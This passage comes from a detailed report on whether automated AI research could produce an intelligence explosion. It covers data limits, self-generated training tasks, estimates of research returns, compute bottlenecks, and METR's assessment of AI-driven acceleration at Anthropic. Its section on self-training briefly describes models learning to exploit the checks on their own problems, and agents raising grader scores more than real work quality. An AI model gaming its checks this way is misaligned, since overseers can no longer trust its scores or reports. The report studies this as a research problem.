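Davidson is more concerned about data quality. Companies have improved their data mostly by extracting what people already know, through filtering text, paying experts or building tasks out of existing software. Davidson calls the best material they can get this way the human-quality ceiling. Beyond it, AI systems would have to create better examples from scratch because there would be none to copy. For instance, a model could work on a problem for a long time, and its developer could then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. AI systems could also write problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Davidson expects both methods to work but to use more computation, which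 is scarce.

The coverage problem arises when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. No such material would exist for a network design that an AI system invented last month. Adding a few write-ups to the training data would not be enough, because models learn little from a handful of examples. An AI system might therefore match human researchers on established methods but fall behind them on those it had just invented. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax.

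To teach models each new method, a company could have AI write a large and varied body of material about it, but he notes that models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human text. The company could also skip promising methods that are too unfamiliar, but that would slow progress too. The tax disappears once models learn from examples about as efficiently as people do, which he expects only late in the explosion.

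Davidson thinks these problems would lengthen every step of the loop by roughly the same proportion, which would not stop progress from accelerating. He would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this is a guess not based on a model. His highest estimate for retraining was that it would make the explosion three times as long. If both delays applied in full, an explosion that would otherwise take eight months would take four years. That probably overstates the combined delay, because much of the work on data could happen during training runs.

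Davidson expects AI to spread from research to other work soon afterwards. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both games, and he expects a sample-efficient learning algorithm to transfer in the same way. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed doubts that a company could find such an algorithm without realistic problems on which to compare candidates. Davidson proposes developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as computer games, accounting software and government systems. That would be a fair test of transfer between digital tasks, but it would be weaker evidence about work whose results depend on how customers, voters or opponents respond.

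### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap being equal at every step. Making each step take 50 per cent longer is like losing a third of the AI researchers, which delays everything but leaves the returns to research effort, $r$, unchanged. A shortage of good data could also lower $r$, which would be worse, by reducing the number of efficiency doublings that a given amount of research brings.

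Davidson accepts that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data. If half of past doublings came from extracting more human knowledge and nothing replaced them, an $r$ of 1.2, the median he used with Houlden, would fall to 0.6, and progress would slow down. He expects AI-made data to replace human data, so the loss should be smaller than half. But losing a sixth of the doublings would be enough to bring $r$ down to 1, and progress slows if it falls any lower.

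As evidence that the effect may be small, he suggests that companies have already been getting close to the human-quality ceiling in many areas, and software progress there has plausibly not slowed. Epoch AI's capabilities index was also still rising steadily in November 2026. But spending on expert data was growing very fast at the same time, and progress may have kept up its pace only because of that spending.

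A handicap that grows from step to step could stop progress from accelerating even if $r$ stayed the same. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after every $N$ software doublings, it keeps accelerating only if the handicap grows less than twofold over those $N$ doublings. Davidson's rough median for $N$ is five, which would allow the handicap to grow by up to 15 per cent per doubling. In the slower case, where $N$ is 17, growth above 4 per cent per doubling would stop the acceleration.

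The handicap would almost certainly grow for a while, because human data would lose its value gradually. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7 and 7.9 months without the handicap. If the handicap is zero on the first step, 25 per cent on the second and 50 per cent from then on, the steps take 12, 13.5, 14.6, 13.1 and 11.8 months. Progress slows for more than two years before it speeds up, and someone watching then could easily conclude that the explosion had failed.

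Longer tasks might make the handicap keep growing. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that companies mostly don't yet train agents on tasks that take a person more than ten hours, and will next need tasks that take 100 or even 1,000 hours. Every practice attempt at such a task uses more computation, and the result is harder to check. But each generation of AI would presumably be better at learning from few examples and at writing tests, which would reduce the handicap. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in a frontier company, but experiments on smaller models give some idea of where problems begin.

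### Models that write their own training tasks

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), a single model invented small programming puzzles and then solved them. In some puzzles it had to predict a short program's output, and in others it had to find an input that would produce a given output. Running the program showed whether the answer was right, so people didn't have to write puzzles or mark answers. The model earned rewards for inventing puzzles it could solve only some of the time. This training raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by about 10 points. Its mathematics score rose by about 15, although every puzzle was about code. The average score rose more in larger models, by about 6 points with 3 billion weights and 13 with 14 billion.

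These results are good evidence that tasks created by models can replace tasks created by humans where a program can check the answer, and that some of the skill transfers. However, the models had already learned from human text during pre-training.

Without a program to check answers, the loop becomes less reliable. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them, treating the second copy's most common answer to each question as correct. A small model, with 4 billion weights, gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But in this experiment, as the model improved and the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

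Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also rewarded a model for matching its own most common answer. At first it improved about as much as a model trained on the true answers. With longer training, it began giving the same answer to every question, which made its answers agree perfectly, and its accuracy collapsed.

*EvoEnv* (2026) addresses a similar failure, in which a model that writes its own problems learns to exploit whatever checks them, until it no longer learns anything from the problems. It has the model write whole environments instead. Each is a Python program that generates new problems, computes the right answers and scores the attempts. The method relies on problems that are much harder to solve than to check. For example, a program can easily multiply two large prime numbers to create a problem in which the model must find them from the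 product.

"Model collapse" usually refers to an older result about text. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the damage was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding synthetic text, instead of replacing the human text with it, prevented the collapse. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would still have all the human text it started with, so this kind of collapse is not a strong reason to expect the loop to fail. But keeping the old text would not help with the paradigm tax, because it contains nothing about the new methods.

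### Where no program can check the answer

Much of the work that companies want from AI can't be tested the way code can be tested by running it. A presentation can be good in many ways and bad in many more, and a rubric has to allow for all of them. Even in coding, automatic checks miss a lot. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. He expects an isolated AI system that improves itself against such measures to improve its scores much more than its work. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

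Davidson answers that, in AI research, the company can always test ideas with real experiments. If an AI system proposes a more efficient training method, the company can train a small model with it and measure the result. Many research skills can be tested this way within hours, and self-generated practice is most likely to improve those skills.

Judgement about what will work at full scale, however, gets feedback only after a large training run. A company that completes four such runs a year would need 16 years to collect the 64 attempts that Mechanize assumes for one task. It would have to train this judgement on small experiments and hope that it carries over to large ones, or keep relying on people for it.

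Davidson concedes that data may significantly delay full automation. AI models have plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research. Human experts would still do much of this work, so his argument that AI could make its own data would not yet apply.

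AI companies have an advantage over a company that wants to automate, say, petroleum engineering, because the experts they need already work for them. Barber and Denain name AI research as a field in which model developers have the expertise to build environments themselves. If 2,000 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on this and took a week per task, as Mechanize's engineers do, they would produce about 10,000 tasks a year. Mercor's gains in corporate law took 1,800 tasks. A year or two of such work could cover a good deal of routine research if the tasks are sound. It would help much less with choosing which ideas deserve a large training run, because nobody yet knows how to write a reliable rubric for that.

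## Diminishing returns and compute: the record of software progress

AI systems that made their own training data would still face diminishing returns and a shortage of chips for testing ideas. Progress accelerates after full automation only if the returns to research effort, $r$, are above 1. Researchers estimate $r$ from the history of software progress, so their estimates depend on how fast AI software has improved and why.

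### How fast software has improved

The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they found that the pre-training computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, gives this estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

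The interval is so wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and partly because models reach top scores on benchmarks too soon to show a long trend. Researchers have two main ways of working with such data. One is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through them. With so few models, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

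The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates computation, performance and release date. The answer then depends on the assumed relationship. Ho's 2024 model treated software as equally good at every company at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist now at METR, has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as little as a ninth of the model's estimate.

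Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the line-drawing method on models from 2023 to 2025. Also in 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues published several figures, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published one. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, including post-training, though he says it could easily change.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
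|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold, overall guess 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The highest figures measure catch-up, meaning how little computation a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation, but the 3 per cent excludes the computation spent on the teacher. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities without adding new ones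 at the frontier. An intelligence explosion needs progress at the frontier, so catch-up rates are probably too high to use in forecasting one.

Simpler comparisons give lower numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this and similar models, Epoch AI infers a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from the same month, lists three other estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or a three- to fourfold gain a year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A gain of several-fold a year is therefore fairly well supported. Tenfold is much less certain because it depends heavily on post-training, for which there is very little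 public data.

### From growth rates to r

Taking logarithms of both sides of the growth model's equation, $A = cR^r$, gives

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R},$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of software efficiency and $g_R$ that of research effort. The formula works as long as both grow at a roughly steady rate, as they did for years.

Cunningham and colleagues use it in its simplest form. They assume that software efficiency has tripled every year and that staff and computing power at the leading companies have roughly tripled too, so $r$ is 1. If research effort did triple each year, other rates of software progress give the following values of $r$.

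| Yearly gain in software efficiency | $r$ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 |

Ho's 80 per cent interval therefore covers loops that fade quickly as well as loops that accelerate very rapidly. His change from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles $r$.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, approximated it by the number of papers published in a field. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated $r$ for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Two of these are outside machine learning: SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of constraints. Chan and colleagues report the 2025 intervals in full.

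| Field | 2024 estimate of $r$ | 2025 estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | – |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | – | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | – |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Language models have the highest central estimate of the three fields in the 2025 work, about 1.9, and their whole interval lies above 1. But computer chess has the best data, a detailed record of the Stockfish program's playing strength over time, and the estimate for chess is below 1. For the AI fields, researchers had only an average growth rate and had to assume that progress was steady.

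Counting only language papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts between layers that draw heavily on work in computer vision. If outside research grew more slowly than research on language models, including it would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate of $r$.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuous terms, staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3, and they gave compute about two thirds of the weight because it took about two thirds of the research budget. With software improving threefold a year ($g_A \approx 1.1$), this gives

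$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3 + 0.33\times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

The same field thus has an $r$ of 1.9 or just under 1, depending on how one counts research.

Even a correct value might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists developed the formula for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The formula also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could delay a singularity even after full automation.

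### Advances that pay off only at larger scale

A more serious doubt is whether all the measured progress came from software. Most estimates credit software with any improvement that the growth in computation does not explain. This works if a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. If it saves more in large runs, part of the apparent software progress came from using more computation.

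Earlier work implied that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from those years on small models, and together these explained less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested would multiply that gain by less than ten. All these innovations together therefore account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

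They then trained models of different sizes and found much of the missing gain. With $10^{15}$ operations, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older network design it replaced. With 30 times as much computation, it was 26 times as efficient. Extended to $10^{23}$ operations, about the size of the largest training runs in their data, the trend implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of this gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group's own summary, concludes that what looks like a stream of inventions may largely reflect the growth of computing power.

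The extrapolation assumes that the trend holds over at least five more orders of magnitude, since the largest experiments used $10^{18}$ operations, and those with LSTMs fewer than $10^{17}$. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or post-training, which probably explain why models kept improving in the year before Ho's review, although training computation grew little. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, so scale cannot account for that improvement.

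Three comparisons suggest roughly how much of past progress depended on scale. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, and a 22,000-fold gain is 14.4, so at most 46 per cent of the doublings appear at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same experiments as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which makes the small-scale share 44 per cent. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found about 1.6-fold a year with model size and the amount of data held fixed, or 43 per cent of the doublings in the standard threefold estimate. These figures all come from the same small group of researchers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks, but half is a reasonable working assumption for the share of progress that depended on scale.

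If half of the doublings came from growth in computation, $r$ is only half as large once the supply of chips stops growing. An $r$ of 1.25 then falls to about 0.6, and each doubling of efficiency takes 52 per cent longer than the last, instead of 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes about ten years instead of six months.

With a higher starting $r$, progress can accelerate even if more of the past doublings depended on growing computation. The limit is 47 per cent of doublings for an $r$ of 1.9 and 52 per cent for 2.1. Ho's faster estimate of software progress and Gundlach's correction therefore nearly cancel out. Chan and colleagues add that most existing estimates leave out post-training and scaffolding, and that including them would raise $r$.

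Halving $r$ may also reduce it too much. A company at the start of an intelligence explosion would have a fixed but enormous number of chips. If its AI researchers discovered something that works only in very large runs, the company could use it immediately. It would lose only the gains that used to come from applying known methods to ever larger runs. The right adjustment depends on how many undiscovered improvements would already work with the computation that companies have.

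Cunningham and colleagues describe the worst case with a simple formula. Let $C$ be capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ training computation, with

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T.$$

Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, no discovery helps until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for other methods. The time needed to reach GPT-2's level has fallen 700-fold, which shows that people can make large gains on a small, fixed target when they concentrate on it.

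Ho doubts that such gains will be easy at the frontier, since researchers would presumably have found the easy ones already. He concludes in his review that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, though he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automation at roughly 15 per cent.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

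After full automation, a company would have far more researchers sharing the same chips, so the pace of research would depend on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which indicates how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift, so its elasticity is close to zero. A farm that can pick fruit by hand or by machine has a high elasticity. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computation per worker, $\sigma$ is 2.

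The usual formula for combining research compute $K$ and labour $L$ into research output $F$ is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a ceiling set by the number of chips. If compute and labour start out equally important, unlimited labour can raise output by a factor of at most $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$.

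| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can add |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 0.9 | about 500-fold |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where software progress can speed up at most 30-fold. That limit would rule out infinite growth but would still allow years of progress in months, until diminishing returns slowed it down. A compute bottleneck therefore rules out an explosion only if $\sigma$ is well below 1.

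When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which leaves one third for labour, so $r$ would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. All their central estimates of $r$ are lower than that. Even Ho's tenfold rate of software progress would raise the OpenAI-based estimate only to about 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ using 27 yearly observations from four companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, and checked how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to people.

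They ran this test in two ways. The first uses computation as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and chips replace each other easily. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, and gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments.

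The two results differ because the price of computation and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee, as one would expect if it could replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that people could not replace those experiments. The choice between the two results depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

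Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs in the second test, the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant.

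One statistical reason to prefer the second version is that adding the size of the largest model to the first calculation makes the estimate fall sharply. If that size did not matter, the estimate should stay the same. However, the first version uses somewhat better data.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Those who expect compute to be less of an obstacle say that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu include this ratio of test size to full size in their model. As long as the ratio stays the same, using smaller tests makes research faster but does not remove the ceiling. If AI researchers became steadily better at predicting large results from small ones, the ceiling would keep rising.

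Some such predictions already work, but Ho's review cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Small-scale tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would work at large scale. For example, training GPT-2 to reason before it answers would probably have looked like a waste of time.

An AI system doing research could also get more out of each experiment by choosing carefully. It could spend far more time than a human on designing each test, checking the code for mistakes and working out what the result would show. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time on decisions in AI research, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. This gain has a limit too, because even a system that always chose the best experiment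 would still need to run some.

More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But the same methods make the largest models more powerful, so experiments may have to become more powerful too, which would offset some of this reduction. A company could avoid this by training smaller final models and using the freed chips for research, though the models it uses would then improve more slowly.

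Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They say it is unclear whether the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs, and accept that if it does, a software intelligence explosion would be impossible.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for $\sigma$. Instead of modelling how people, AI systems and chips combine, they ask how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If $u$ is that proportional increase, AI progress sustains its own acceleration when

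$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The 6.5 comes from past models, whose scores rose by about 6.5 points each time the logarithm of training computation rose by 1. If $r$ is 1, $u$ must be at least 0.15, or 15 per cent per point.

Tripling software efficiency in a year raises the index by about 7 points. If each point increases research effort by 15 per cent, a 7-point rise roughly triples it. Better AI would then contribute as much extra effort as companies have been getting each year from new staff and chips, and progress would no longer depend on that growth.

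Their rough estimate of the present value is 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is very probably too high, and faster staff do not speed up research in proportion if experiments still wait for chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a factor of only 1.4 to 2, or 2 to 4 per cent per point. The loop would then have to be about four to seven times stronger, which is close to Naam's judgement that it falls short by a factor of five to ten.

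The threshold is just as uncertain. If software has improved tenfold a year, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If software has improved threefold a year but half of that rate depended on growing computation, $r$ is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 31 per cent. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether an explosion has begun.

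Cunningham and colleagues think that $u$ is probably rising, since each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than earlier ones did. But progress could also come in temporary spurts. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each take half of the training computation, the total can fall by at most half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50 per cent of their capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

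One experiment offers a hint that AI agents may reach diminishing returns sooner than human researchers do. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, a task that human contributors had already worked on for a long time. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas spending on human labour kept bringing returns. The experiment covered only one task and one kind of agent, and better models may get further before their progress stalls.

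In a separate note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration a loose first draft. They say that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What data would decide

AI companies could settle much of this with information they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part has changed. There are no public figures for spending on running AI researchers. Yearly figures for experiments would replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio of one third. Records of the size of the experiments would be even more useful, because they would show whether researchers need larger experiments as the largest models grow.

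Researchers cannot fully separate cause from effect using spending records, since a company may hire people and buy chips for the same reason. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents to keep costs down.

Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other, doubling either one alone should add little, and doubling both should add a lot. If they are good substitutes, doubling the number of researchers should bring a large gain even without more compute. However, managers know only the scale of research they have worked at, and full automation would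 go far beyond it by multiplying research labour hundreds of times.

To find out how far progress depends on scale, researchers would have to repeat Gundlach's comparisons with much larger models and include improvements in data and post-training. Only the leading companies have enough chips for the largest of these tests.

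## What automated AI research has achieved so far

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's examination of Anthropic's records. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mainly because of AI. Readers cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it. Separate tests suggest that AI systems are much better at reaching a goal they are given than at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

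### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, and how much of the change AI has caused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

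METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, but it saw their benchmark scores. It also learned when each model became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. A model can begin to speed up research on that day, which may come long before customers can use it.

The published estimate, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of difficulty across tasks, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted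 the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 |
| The same scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |

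METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025.

Released models alone show less acceleration. Epoch AI's public index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. Anthropic calculated that Claude Opus 4.7 was within error of the company's old trend, although the earlier Claude Mythos Preview was well above it. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change. Newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about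 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. New training methods can also speed up progress, even when AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

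METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, but with AI they now try far more ideas. If AI causes 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone makes progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7.

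Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But most of the acceleration so far has come from AI helping people. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon do so.

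### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers go faster. Readers can see the main benchmark results, but they have to take METR's word for the 80 per cent figure and the absence of bottlenecks, the two findings that matter most for whether the loop will accelerate further.

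There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding therefore doesn't seem to reflect what the researchers already believed. However, the team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

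A comparison with Anthropic's earlier statements shows how much outsiders can miss. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

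A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, uses it in the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

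### From a doubled pace to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup at roughly tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

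She begins with the two sources of growth in effective compute, training computation and software. Training computation has not been growing faster than before, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If software caused a share $s$ of past progress, and the overall pace is now $a$ times what it was, software progress must have sped up by a factor of

$$f = 1+\frac{a-1}{s}.$$

For a doubling, this gives 3 if software previously caused half of progress and 2.5 if it caused two thirds. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. The calculation assumes that a faster rise on the benchmark index means proportionally faster growth in effective compute.

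Software progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on labour, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so the required uplift in labour is $f^2$, or between 4 and 9. If labour has a weight of $w$ instead of one half, the required uplift is $f^{1/w}$. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of about one third, which raises the required uplift to about $f^3$, or roughly 8 to 27.

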